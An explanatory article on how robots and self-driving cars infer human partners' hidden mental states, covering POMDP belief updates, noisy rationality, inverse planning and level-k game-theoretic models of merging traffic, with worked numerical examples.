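# How robots infer the hidden mental states of human partners while planning in real time, and what happens when they assume the wrong kind of rationality

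## What a robot has to guess about the person next to it

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and assembly-line arms work close to people, whose next actions depend partly on mental states that no sensor can measure. A camera or laser scanner can locate a person and track their speed, but it cannot detect whether they have noticed the robot, what they expect it to do, or how carefully they are choosing their next move. Roboticists treat these as unknown quantities, estimate them from the person's behaviour, and use the estimates to choose the robot's next action. The mathematics comes from probability theory and game theory, and many of the assumptions about people come from cognitive science and behavioural economics.

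Merging traffic is the usual test. A robot car has to leave its lane and starts moving into the next one, slightly ahead of a car with a human driver. The driver does not slow down. The gap is closing, and the robot car has a second or two to continue, hold its position or pull back.

A constant speed has several possible explanations. The driver may be inattentive and not have seen the robot car. They may be assertive, having seen it and decided to keep their place. They may be careless, misjudging the gap and keeping their speed when slowing down would suit them better. Or they may be mistaken about the robot's plan, taking its sideways movement for drift or for the hesitation of a machine that always gives way.

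If the robot car edges further in, the other driver's response depends on which explanation is true. An inattentive driver will probably carry on, and an assertive one may speed up. A careless driver may well correct the error soon after. A driver who misread the robot's plan is likely to brake once it becomes obvious, so a more decisive movement could help with that driver but cause a crash with the inattentive one.

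Some traffic models already include part of this list. In *To Signal or Not to Signal?*, Bitar, Solernou Crusat and colleagues (2025) simulate a lane change in which the driver in the main lane has a level of attention (full, partial or none) and an intention (cooperative or punitive). A punitive driver tailgates a car that joined without consent. A driver without full attention continues for a while as if the road ahead were free, and does nothing to prevent a collision. The driver knows their own intention but not their own level of attention, so even an honest driver could not report both.

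### Physical states, goals and latent states

The *physical state* is what the robot can measure, mainly positions and speeds. A *goal* is what the person is trying to do, such as reach an exit. A *latent state* is any property of the person that affects their behaviour but the robot cannot measure directly. An unknown goal is a latent state, and some planners infer nothing else. For example, the robot in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026), which has to intercept a moving target in a crowd, treats every pedestrian's position as known exactly and is uncertain only about which of a finite list of places each one is heading for.

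Knowing a driver's goal is not enough to predict what they will do in the merge. The inattentive driver and the assertive driver both want to continue along the lane, but they differ in how they get from that goal to an action. The hidden states that matter here are therefore mostly mental: attention, depth of reasoning, proneness to error, and beliefs about the robot.

A *reward function* gives each outcome a numerical score based on an agent's goals and preferences, and the agent is modelled as trying to maximise that score. *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans’ Latent States* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tests a planner on a forced merge much like the one above, and scores each outcome by a weighted sum of features such as safety, comfort and progress. A driver who weights progress heavily will look assertive.

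The *human model* is the robot's rule for assigning a probability to each human action, given the situation and the latent state. In most models in this field, better-scoring actions are more probable but not certain. This assumption is called noisy rationality. The *belief* is the robot's probability distribution over the possible latent states.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, combines these pieces. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought the relevant techniques from operations research into artificial intelligence. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) compactly defines a POMDP as a tuple (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, μ₀). S, A and O are the sets of states, robot actions and observations. T gives the probability of each next state, and Z the probability of each observation. R is the reward, γ is a discount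 that makes later rewards count for less, and μ₀ is the initial probability distribution over states. The robot looks for a policy (a rule that maps beliefs to actions) that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

Tian and colleagues add the person to that definition by combining the physical state x with the latent state θ. The full state is then the pair (x, θ), of which the robot observes only x. If the robot takes action u and the human takes action h, the next physical state is x′ = f(x, u, h). The robot does not know h in advance, so the transition rule T sums over the possible human actions, weighting each by its probability under the human model P(h | x, θ). The planner can then handle a driver's state of mind with the same equations it would use for an unseen patch of ice. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes the same treatment for humanoid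 robots that hand over objects or carry a load with someone, where the person's intent is the hidden part of the state.

The belief follows in two steps. The robot first predicts, using T, how the full state might develop, and then corrects the prediction against what it observes. If it observes the physical state exactly, can work out from it what the person did, and the latent state stays fixed, the two steps collapse into Bayes' rule:

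b′(θ) ∝ P(h | x, θ) · b(θ)

The new belief in each latent state is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that the human model assigned to what the person actually did. Tian and colleagues hold the latent state fixed during each encounter. This assumption is convenient, but it excludes people whose state changes partway through, such as a driver who looks up from a phone halfway through a merge.

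If the model is right, the belief contains everything in the history of the interaction that bears on the best next action, so the robot can discard the rest. But *Belief-State Engine* notes that finding this action exactly is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon, which makes large problems intractable in practice, and undecidable over an infinite one. The merge is a large problem. Tian and colleagues divide the physical state alone into a grid of 345,600 cells, and every additional latent state adds another copy of the grid. Working planners therefore approximate, often by searching a tree of sampled futures.

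### One update, worked through

Suppose the robot car considers only two kinds of driver. Before the merge, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the driver being attentive and 0.2 to the driver being distracted. In its human model, an attentive driver has a 0.3 chance of not slowing in a given moment, and a distracted driver has a 0.9 chance. The chance for attentive drivers is above zero because some of them are assertive or careless.

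The driver does not slow. The weight on distraction becomes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the weight on attention 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives a belief in distraction of about 0.43. Attention is still more likely because the prior favoured it. If the driver again fails to slow, the belief in distraction rises to about 0.69. Slowing is stronger evidence of attention than a steady speed is of distraction. If the driver had slowed at the first moment, the belief in distraction would have dropped to about 0.03.

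The figure of 0.69 is correct only if the two observations are independent given the latent state, meaning that once we know whether the driver is attentive, the first observation does not help predict the second. Consecutive observations of a driver violate this condition in at least two ways. First, people take time to react, so Bitar and colleagues include a delay before either driver can respond to the other. During that delay, attentive and distracted drivers look the same, so a steady speed should not change the belief at all. Second, after the delay, a driver who has decided to hold their speed keeps holding it, so one decision produces many successive readings. If the second observation merely repeats the first, the belief should stay at 0.43.

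Faster computers make the mistake worse because they let a robot count more readings per second as separate evidence. Each steady-speed observation in the example triples the odds of distraction. Tian and colleagues' planner runs eight times a second. If a robot treated eight readings in one second as separate evidence, the odds would rise from 1:4 to about 1,640:1. Their human model advances in half-second steps, which reduces the double counting but does not eliminate it.

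One remedy is to discount the evidence. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for cars that repeatedly merge past the same drivers. The controller estimates a driver's current strategy from the last five time steps, multiplying the weight of the evidence by 0.7 for each step further into the past. For its estimate of what the driver thinks of the robot, which changes more slowly, it also divides the logarithm of the evidence by three. In the two-driver example, the same division would make the first observation multiply the odds of distraction by about 1.44 instead of 3, raising the belief in distraction to 0.27 instead of 0.43. The amount of discounting has to be tuned, and discounting delays correct conclusions as well as false ones.

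The probabilities 0.3 and 0.9 are invented, and better ones are hard to find. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* argues that researchers still lack fundamental knowledge of how drivers influence one another from moment to moment. A model with only two types of driver is also crude, because it has no category for a driver who is watching closely but has misread the robot's plan. Since the robot's belief across the two types must add up to one, the update will still sort that driver into "attentive" or "distracted".

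### Why early planners assumed rational partners

The simplest way to plan around people is to treat them as moving obstacles. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) describes cars that plan this way and get stuck at four-way stops or never manage to merge onto a highway, because they don't consider that other drivers would slow down for them.

Once the robot car allows for those reactions, its best move depends on what the driver will do, which depends on what the driver expects the robot car to do. Game theory handles this circularity with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by deviating alone. According to Bitar and colleagues, Kita took this approach in one of the first game-theoretic models of lane changing, which had two players with two options each, complete information, and parameters calibrated against real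 traffic. Tian and colleagues still describe modeling agents as perfectly rational and in equilibrium as a standard approach. It is appealing because the designer needs only the two reward functions and doesn't have to estimate the driver's error rate or account for lapses of attention.

Suppose that in the merge, each side scores 2 for going first, 1 for giving way, 0 if both wait and −10 if they collide. There are two equilibria, meaning outcomes where neither side gains by changing course alone. Either the robot car goes and the driver gives way, or the driver goes and the robot car waits. The robot can't tell from the theory which one the driver has in mind. Dragan raises this ambiguity for games in which the two sides have different rewards. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) say in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that most real problems have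 several equilibria even when human and robot want exactly the same thing, and that without some way of signalling, neither can know which one the other will pick.

Dragan also objects that computing the equilibria is intractable and that solving the game is a poor description of how people make everyday decisions. The last objection seems the most serious for safety. A robot car that has settled on the equilibrium in which it goes first will expect the driver to brake, because −10 is worse than 1, but a driver who has not seen the robot car is not comparing those payoffs.

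Some planners kept the assumption that people are rational but dropped the equilibrium. In the leader-follower version, the robot assumes the person will take its plan as given and respond as well as possible, so it can choose the plan whose response suits it best. Dragan reports that this produced cars that merged in front of people, relying on their ability to slow down. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) notes that one vehicle may become too aggressive and the rest too cautious. An even simpler assumption is that the person shares the robot's reward function, which lets the robot plan for both of them as though it controlled the person too.

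*EvoQRE* (2026) criticises recent traffic simulations for still relying on equilibrium models. It argues that perceptual noise, cognitive limits and differing attitudes to risk are structural features of human driving rather than stray errors.

### From inverse planning to robots

The alternative to solving the game came largely from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running a model of planning backwards. Forward planning goes from a goal and a situation to actions. *Inverse planning* starts from the observed actions and uses Bayes' rule to recover the goal:

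P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

This is the same belief update as in the merge, but with a goal in place of θ. The middle term assumes that agents tend to take efficient routes to their goals, with some noise. The same group had already described the idea in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005).

In the first of the 2009 experiments, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze containing three marked goals. When the animation paused partway, they rated how likely each goal was. The best model allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and its predictions had a cross-validated correlation of 0.97 with the participants' ratings. A model with one fixed goal reached 0.82, and a rule that used only the latest move reached 0.96. This rule did worse than the best model mainly on trials in which the latest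 move was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. If the dot had gone around a wall instead of through a gap that led straight to goal B, participants rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B. The rule gave the two goals about equal ratings because it didn't take the detour into account.

These results are good evidence that people *interpret* movement by assuming approximate rationality, at least for dots in mazes seen from above. They don't establish whether people *act* with approximate rationality, and a robot that uses inverse planning to read a driver depends on that. The 2009 models also assume that the agent sees its whole environment. Baker and colleagues sketched a fuller scheme in which beliefs depend on what the agent can perceive, but did not implement it. Their tests did not cover two explanations of the steady speed, inattention and a mistaken view of the robot's plan.

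Dragan argues in a 2017 paper that robots need "models of cognition" for people just as they need models of physics for objects, and cites Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* for the assumption that people are approximately rational. In one experiment the paper summarises, 234 participants played an online game in which they shared a route-planning puzzle with a robot avatar. Teams finished faster when the robot revised its plan after each human move than when it kept to its original plan, and they did better still when it used Bayes' rule to infer the person's next target. The human and robot had the same goal in this game, which is seldom true of drivers competing for a gap in traffic.

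Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled hidden variables other than goals. They grouped workers into a few types by how they preferred to do a task and made the type the latent state of a POMDP. They later treated a person's willingness to adapt to the robot as a latent state too. Mun and colleagues' 2026 controller tracks where the driver places the robot on a scale from assertive to defensive, which covers at least one way the driver can be mistaken. The driver may also have beliefs about what the robot expects, and this nesting can continue indefinitely. Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2026), in *Latent Perspective-Taking via a Schrödinger Bridge in Influence-Augmented Local Models*, point out that exact inference over such nested beliefs is intractable.

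These estimates are also hard to check. In simulation, Mun and colleagues could compare their estimates with the true hidden states because they had programmed those states. No true values existed for the 30 people in their driving study, so they computed substitute values afterward by fitting the recorded driving. The fit used much of the same structure as the estimator, including its assumed link between a driver's view of the robot and the driver's strategy. The small errors therefore show that the estimator can recover in real time roughly what the same assumptions yield in hindsight, but they don't show whether those assumptions match what the drivers were thinking.

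## Noisy rationality as a model of human error

The worked update used an invented 0.3 chance that an attentive driver keeps their speed. Robots usually calculate such figures by assuming noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which a mistake becomes rarer the more it costs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the standard formula for the probability that a person in situation s takes action a:

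P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the action's value, the total reward the person expects from taking it and continuing from there. The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person, so the probabilities add to one. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches a perfect optimiser.

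Suppose the driver behind the robot car can yield, with a value of 2, or continue, with a value of 1. The formula then reduces to P(yield) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The driver yields with probability 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The 27% chance of continuing at β = 1 happens to be close to the invented 0.3.

Now suppose continuing would cause a crash and has a value of −8. At β = 1, the formula predicts that the driver will continue about once in 22,000 such encounters. That rate may be reasonable for someone who is watching the road but, as with the equilibrium models, it is far too low for a driver who has not seen the robot car.

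### β depends on the scale of the rewards

If we double both values, to 4 and 2, the driver yields 88% of the time at β = 1, the same as with the original values at β = 2. The formula always multiplies β by a value, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. We therefore can't interpret a person's β of 3 without knowing the units of the reward function, and we can't compare β values from papers that use different reward functions.

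When researchers estimate β and the rewards together, the data can't determine the scale of either. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, fitted a version of the formula to 7,636 real lane changes recorded by Waymo's self-driving cars. They classed the behaviour of the car changing lanes and of the car behind it as cooperative or defective. They then estimated 216 coefficients for the drivers' rewards, along with six values of β for different roles and pairings of human and automated vehicles. Halving all the rewards for one role and pairing while doubling its β would leave every prediction unchanged, so the split between them depends on a penalty on large coefficients and a ceiling of 10 on β. A higher β for one group in a fit like this is therefore weak evidence that the group drove more carefully.

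### Where the formula comes from

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) shows that if desirability grows exponentially with reward, Luce's rule becomes the noisy-rationality formula. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also cites the economist Daniel McFadden's random utility model, in which a person adds a random error to the value of each option and picks the option with the largest total. If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly.

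Game theorists use the formula for players whose values depend on each other's choices. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, both sides follow the formula and each is right about the other's probabilities. As β rises, the result approaches a Nash equilibrium. Noise does not always settle who goes first. In the earlier merging game, each side gets 2 for going first, 1 for giving way, 0 if both wait and −10 for a collision. At β = 1, the game has three quantal response equilibria. In one, the robot car goes 88% of the time and the driver almost never does. In another, the roles are reversed, and in the third, each goes about 24% of the time. At β = 0.3, only one equilibrium remains, but in it each side goes about a third of the time, so they collide in roughly one encounter in nine.

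Roboticists adopted the formula largely through *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a method for recovering a reward function from recorded behaviour. Many probability distributions over trajectories can match the recorded averages of features such as speed and spacing. The method selects the one with the highest entropy, which adds the fewest further assumptions. A trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Dragan uses this version to update a robot's belief about a person's reward function. It is still the usual choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for example, applies the same rule to several kinds of human feedback, including demonstrations and emergency-stop button presses.

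The formula is appealing partly because it takes little computation once the robot has the values. It adds a single parameter, and the belief update needs one exponential per action for each latent state. Whole trajectories are harder because the denominator then covers infinitely many of them. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) replaces the full set with a finite sample of plausible acceleration and steering profiles. It also keeps a belief over only a few values of β, which makes the update fast enough to run while driving.

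### Counting the same option twice

Sampling makes the probabilities depend on which options the designer lists. Suppose the list contains two versions of "continue", one at 50 km/h and one at 51 km/h, each with a value of 1. The driver's situation is unchanged, but at β = 1 the chance of yielding falls from 73% to 58%, since exp(2) / (exp(2) + 2·exp(1)) ≈ 0.58. With ten versions it falls to 21%. A robot car with the longer list would predict less cooperation from the same driver. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's rule in 1960. It is more serious in robotics than in models of shopping because trajectories form a continuum, so nearly every option has close neighbours.

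Bobu and colleagues correct for this by dividing the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many similar ones there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its total reward. The similarity s(ξ, ξ′) is highest when two trajectories have identical features, such as length or distance from an obstacle, and shrinks towards zero as the features diverge. If the two versions of "continue" count as identical, with a similarity of 1, each keeps half its weight and the chance of yielding returns to 73%. If their similarity is 0.5, the chance is 67%.

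To test the correction, Bobu and colleagues showed people online a grid with an obstacle and asked them to choose a path around it. One group chose between a path on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5% chose the left. A second group of 37 people saw the same paths plus two more on the right. The uncorrected formula predicted that 23% of this group would choose the left path, and the corrected one predicted no change from the first group. The result was 41%, which differed significantly from the uncorrected prediction but not from the corrected one. With only 37 people making one choice each, the result is stronger evidence against the uncorrected formula than for the corrected one. Participants also chose between drawn lines, with no time pressure and nobody else on the grid.

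In a second study, Bobu and colleagues tested how much a robot's conclusions depend on which trajectories it samples. Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. The researchers inferred each person's preferences repeatedly, using different samples of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, inferences from the corrected model were more consistent than those from the uncorrected model with samples of 10, 30 or 100, but they found no difference with 300 or more. When they pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the uncorrected model was more consistent at the smallest sample size. The results favour the correction for a robot car in a merge, which has time for few samples and only one driver to learn from.

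Someone still has to decide which paths count as similar. Two paths a metre apart are nearly the same on an open road, but not if the corner of the robot car lies between them.

### People who make the same mistake every time

The formula treats errors as random, but many human errors are habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C and takes A four days in a row, although B is the shortest. Noisy rationality still predicts B on the fifth day. If the robot already knows the person's reward function, the formula makes each action depend only on the current situation, so past choices don't change its prediction.

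Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the exponential rule to policies. A policy here is the person's whole way of behaving, with action probabilities for every situation:

p(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns. The robot uses this *Boltzmann policy distribution* as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts. It then predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible.

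Suppose, as an extreme case of the merge, that 73% of drivers always yield and 27% never do. Before meeting a driver, the robot car expects yielding with probability 73%, as it would under the ordinary formula at β = 1. If this driver then refuses to yield once, the ordinary formula still gives 73% for the next encounter, whereas a belief over policies gives zero. Using a belief over policies also reduces the double counting described earlier, because the robot already expects a driver who has held their speed to keep holding it.

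There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns a vector of random numbers into a policy. The training rewarded both high scores and variety among the policies. They then ran 50,000 sampled policies and trained a second network on the results to predict the next action from the history so far. None of this required human data, because they already knew the reward function.

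They tested the predictions on recordings of pairs of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Each session lasted about three minutes. In all three kitchen layouts, ordinary noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy human actions and needs recordings from the same kitchen to do so.

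The comparison with random guessing makes noisy rationality look worse than it should. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", or doing nothing, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" often. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, noisy rationality predicted better, but still worse than the other two models. They also trained robot partners on each human model and paired them with a simulated person. Partners trained on the policy distribution did better than those trained on noisy rationality in every layout. Giving them a memory of the person's earlier actions made little difference, so the test did not show a benefit from adapting to the individual. A robot car may also have little time to learn a driver's habits, because it may see the driver for only a few seconds.

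Other consistent errors need models of their own. For example, *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) models people who give too much weight to rare accidents. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating such biases as noise can be worse than learning nothing from the person's behaviour.

### What β measures

A low β can mean that a person is careless, or that the robot has a poor model of a careful person. For example, a driver may avoid braking because a child is asleep in the back. If the robot's reward function leaves out smooth driving, the robot mistakes the steady speed for an error and lowers its estimate of β. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects economists' models of sequential choice with robotics, notes that a model's features inevitably miss things the person cared about.

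*EvoQRE* fitted β to recorded human driving and obtained averages of about 9.1 for highway merging and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic, a larger difference than we would expect if β were a stable trait. Drivers may be less precise in left turns because they are harder, or the reward function may describe left turns less well. Using a separate β for each scenario improved the fit by 6% over a fixed value of 10, but some of that improvement may come from 10 being too high, since the average fitted value was 7.2.

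Other models let β vary by design. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the situation, β(s). *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) learns a different value for each distance from the point where the two cars' paths cross, on the grounds that drivers' sense of collision risk affects how rationally they act. These models should fit better, but it is hard to regard β as part of a driver's character if it changes several times during one turn.

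*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) raises a deeper objection to reading β as a limit on someone's reasoning. To follow the formula exactly, a person would have to know the value of every action perfectly and make mistakes only when choosing between them. But a driver who misjudges the gap is already wrong about how good an action is before choosing it.

Tian and colleagues' safety paper instead treats β as the robot's confidence in its human model, and lowers it when the person does things that are improbable under the model. The interpretation matters in practice because a robot car should give a careless driver more room, but if the model is wrong, its predictions about the next driver are suspect too.

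Designers who can't estimate β have to guess it. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested wrong guesses in simulated grid worlds, with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal, and found it better to guess slightly too low than too high. A robot with a low guess infers less from each action, so it learns more slowly but is misled less by a single odd action.

### Recent tests and replacements

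In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) compared human models using recordings of five people building houses in *Minecraft*. Their noisily rational model was a network trained to earn reward, with a bonus for acting randomly. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probability to what people did. The noisily rational model scored 12.23 and the best behaviour-cloning model scored 1.89. The noisily rational model was also much more competent than people, finishing 79% of a house in three minutes compared with their 25%. The network only approximates the noisy-rationality formula, so training may account for part of the gap.

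Copying people had the opposite problem. The cloned model's small errors accumulated, and after 20 minutes it had built 71% of the house, while people had built 95%. The best compromise used the cloned model to guide a search for rewarding actions. It scored 1.98 and built at close to human speed.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exponential form but changes how far ahead the person is assumed to look. The standard method assumes that people add up rewards over the entire future. The new model combines several shorter horizons and lets the mixture depend on the situation. It was tested on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The model's top guess was correct for 65% of pedestrians' actions, up from 55% with the standard method, and for 72% of drivers'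 actions, up from 63%. For pedestrians, a single short horizon already reached 61%, so more of the gain came from shortening the horizon than from varying it. Behaviour cloning still predicted best, at 69% for pedestrians and 79% for drivers, though on the highway a simple rule based on the time left before a collision also reached 79%.

A designer can also do without the noise formula. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces it with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and identifies the reward functions compatible with those limits. This avoids choosing β, but the limits alone do not give the robot car the action probabilities it needs to update its beliefs.

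The formula also doesn't describe when a person will act, and the safety of a merge can depend on that timing. *Drift-diffusion models* predict both the choice and the time it takes by representing a decision as evidence that builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), Markkula and colleagues used such models to reproduce the full spread of people's response times when deciding whether to accept a gap in traffic. The spread matters because a driver who yields two seconds late may still hit the robot car, and an average would hide such slow responses.

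## Limits on how far people reason about each other

Noisy-rationality models give each action a probability based on its value, but in a merge that value depends on what the other car does. In equilibrium models, each side predicts the other correctly. Behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games, offers an alternative in which people reason about each other for only a step or two.

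### Level-k and related models

A *level-k model* assigns each person a reasoning level, k. A level-0 player follows a simple rule and does not reason about anyone else. In most laboratory work, that rule is to pick at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and chooses the best response. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level 1, and so on. *CHARMS* (2025), a level-k driving model, justifies the assumption that others are exactly one level lower by citing evidence that people overestimate their own reasoning.

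In a *cognitive hierarchy*, players have a more accurate picture of the population. A level-2 player knows that it contains both level-0 and level-1 players and responds to the mixture. In general, a level-k player expects others to act according to

Σ f(j) · π_j / Σ f(j), summed over levels j from 0 to k − 1

where f(j) is the share of people at level j and π_j gives their action probabilities. The economists Camerer, Ho and Chong proposed a Poisson distribution for f, so that a single number τ, its mean, fixes the share at every level.

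*Quantal level-k* keeps the simpler belief that everyone else is one level lower, but replaces the best response with the noisy-rationality formula:

π_k(a) ∝ exp(β · Q(a | π_{k−1}))

Here Q(a | π_{k−1}) is the value of action a against someone who behaves as level k − 1. A driver with a low β often fails to take the action they think best, while a driver with a low k may choose well given wrong assumptions about the other driver. Adding the same noise to a cognitive hierarchy gives a *quantal cognitive hierarchy*.

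### What people do in laboratory games

The clearest evidence for separate levels comes from guessing games. In Rosemarie Nagel's version, each member of a group names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. In equilibrium everyone names 0. But people's first guesses cluster around 33 and 22, which are 50 multiplied by two-thirds once and twice.

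*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) uses 16 games that separate the levels more sharply. Each of two players earns more the closer their guess is to their partner's guess multiplied by a personal target. Suppose you may guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 0.7, and your partner may guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 1.3. At level 1, you take the middle of your partner's range, 500, and guess 350. At level 2, you expect your partner to take the middle of your range, 300, and guess 390, so you guess 273. Your equilibrium guess is 100.

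The 88 participants received no feedback between games, so they had little chance to learn. Forty-three of them matched one type's prediction almost exactly in at least seven games: 20 at level 1, 12 at level 2, three at level 3 and eight in equilibrium. A guess could take hundreds of values, so these matches could hardly have happened by chance. The other 45 were harder to classify. After examining records of which information people looked up and checking for spurious matches, Costa-Gomes and Crawford still could not classify 33 of the 88.

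In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013) pooled ten studies, with 13,863 choices from 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to some of the games and tested it on the rest. Quantal level-k predicted best overall among the established models, which suggests that shallow reasoning and noisy choice both matter. The fitted quantal level-k model put 32% of players at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2. Nash equilibrium predicted poorly, and in 82% of the games every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person chose.

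The guessing-game results show no similarly large share at level 0, partly because Costa-Gomes and Crawford did not include a level-0 type. In both studies, level 1 is more common than level 2. Neither supports a model in which most people reason three or more steps ahead.

### Two cars in a merge

The merging game from earlier (2 for going first, 1 for giving way, 0 if both wait, −10 for a collision) shows how the recursion works when β is 1. Tian and colleagues use a level-0 driver who treats other cars as static obstacles. In the game, that driver assumes the other car will stay put, so going is worth 2, waiting is worth 0, and the driver goes 88% of the time.

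A level-0 driver goes 88% of the time. A level-1 driver expects the other car to do the same, which makes going worth about −8.6 and waiting about 0.9, so the level-1 driver goes only about once in 13,000 encounters. A level-2 driver expects the other car to wait and therefore also goes 88% of the time.

When a level-1 driver meets a level-2 driver, the level-2 driver goes first in 88% of encounters, and in nearly all the rest both wait. Two level-1 drivers almost always both wait. Two level-2 drivers both go and crash in 78% of encounters.

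Tian and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic simulation, in which two cars started side by side at 12 metres per second and β was 1 for both. When a level-1 driver met a level-2 driver, the merge went smoothly. Two level-1 drivers reached a deadlock in which the merging car stayed out of a gap it could safely have taken. Two level-2 drivers could collide because each expected the other to yield.

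In the smooth merge, the level-1 driver assumes the other driver is level 0 when they are actually level 2. The mistake does no harm because level-0 and level-2 drivers both go rather than yield. For the same reason, a robot in the simple game could not tell level 0 from level 2 by watching whether the driver yields. A driver who holds their speed behind the robot car might not be thinking about it at all, or might be counting on it to back off.

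The choice between level-k and a cognitive hierarchy can reverse these predictions. Suppose level-0 and level-1 drivers occur in the laboratory proportions of 32 to 42. Under a noisy cognitive hierarchy, a level-2 driver then expects the other car to go 38% of the time, and goes only 5% of the time, compared with 88% under level-k. This driver would go more than half the time only if level 0 made up less than about 17% of the lower levels. The laboratory data tend to support the hierarchy. When Wright and Leyton-Brown varied the assumptions of quantal level-k, players in all the best models with six or fewer parameters responded to the whole mixture of levels below them. They recommend a two-parameter version in which τ is 1.12, which puts about 33% of people at level 0, 37% at level 1 and 20% at level 2.

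### Computing the policies in advance

A real merge involves a sequence of decisions, so Q has to include everything that follows from an action. Tian and colleagues compute it before the drive by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. They start with the level-0 rule, which specifies what the other car does in every state. With that fixed, the level-1 driver faces an ordinary planning problem with only one decision maker:

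V_k(x) = max_a E[r(x′) + γ · V_k(x′)]

V_k(x) is the value of physical state x to a level-k driver, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and x′ is the next state. The expectation E averages over the other car's actions, weighted by their level k − 1 probabilities. The algorithm repeatedly sweeps through the whole grid of states, recalculating each state's value from the current values of its successor states, until the values stop changing. It then calculates Q for every action and applies the noisy-rationality formula. The resulting level-1 policy becomes the other car's behaviour in the level-2 calculation.

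Tian and colleagues stop at level 2 and use three values of β (0.5, 0.8 and 1.0), which gives 12 policies for two cars. During the merge, the robot only has to look up the probability of the driver's action under each combination of k and β, and update its belief by Bayes' rule. But the tables are large, and adding another human-driven car with the same 40 positions and six speeds would make the grid 240 times larger.

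The calculation simplifies people in two ways. Because the equation takes a max, drivers value an action as though they will choose perfectly afterwards, even though the model adds noise to those later choices. Drivers also assume that the other car has the same β as they do. In the laboratory games, Wright and Leyton-Brown found that quantal level-k fitted best when level-2 players greatly overestimated how noisy level-1 players were, taking their β to be 0.05 instead of 0.16. The researchers suspect that the low value came from the model approximating a cognitive hierarchy, since a very noisy level-1 player looks much like a mixture of levels 0 and 1.

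### When the robot assumes it leads

The leader-follower model mentioned earlier, which economists call a *Stackelberg game*, avoids levels by giving the cars different roles. If the robot leads, it chooses

u* = argmax_u R_R(u, h*(u)), where h*(u) = argmax_h R_H(u, h)

R_R and R_H are the rewards of the robot and the human, and h*(u) is the human follower's best response to the robot's action u. In the merging game, a driver who sees the robot car go gets 1 by giving way and −10 by crashing, so the driver gives way. The robot gets 2 by going and 1 by waiting, so it always goes.

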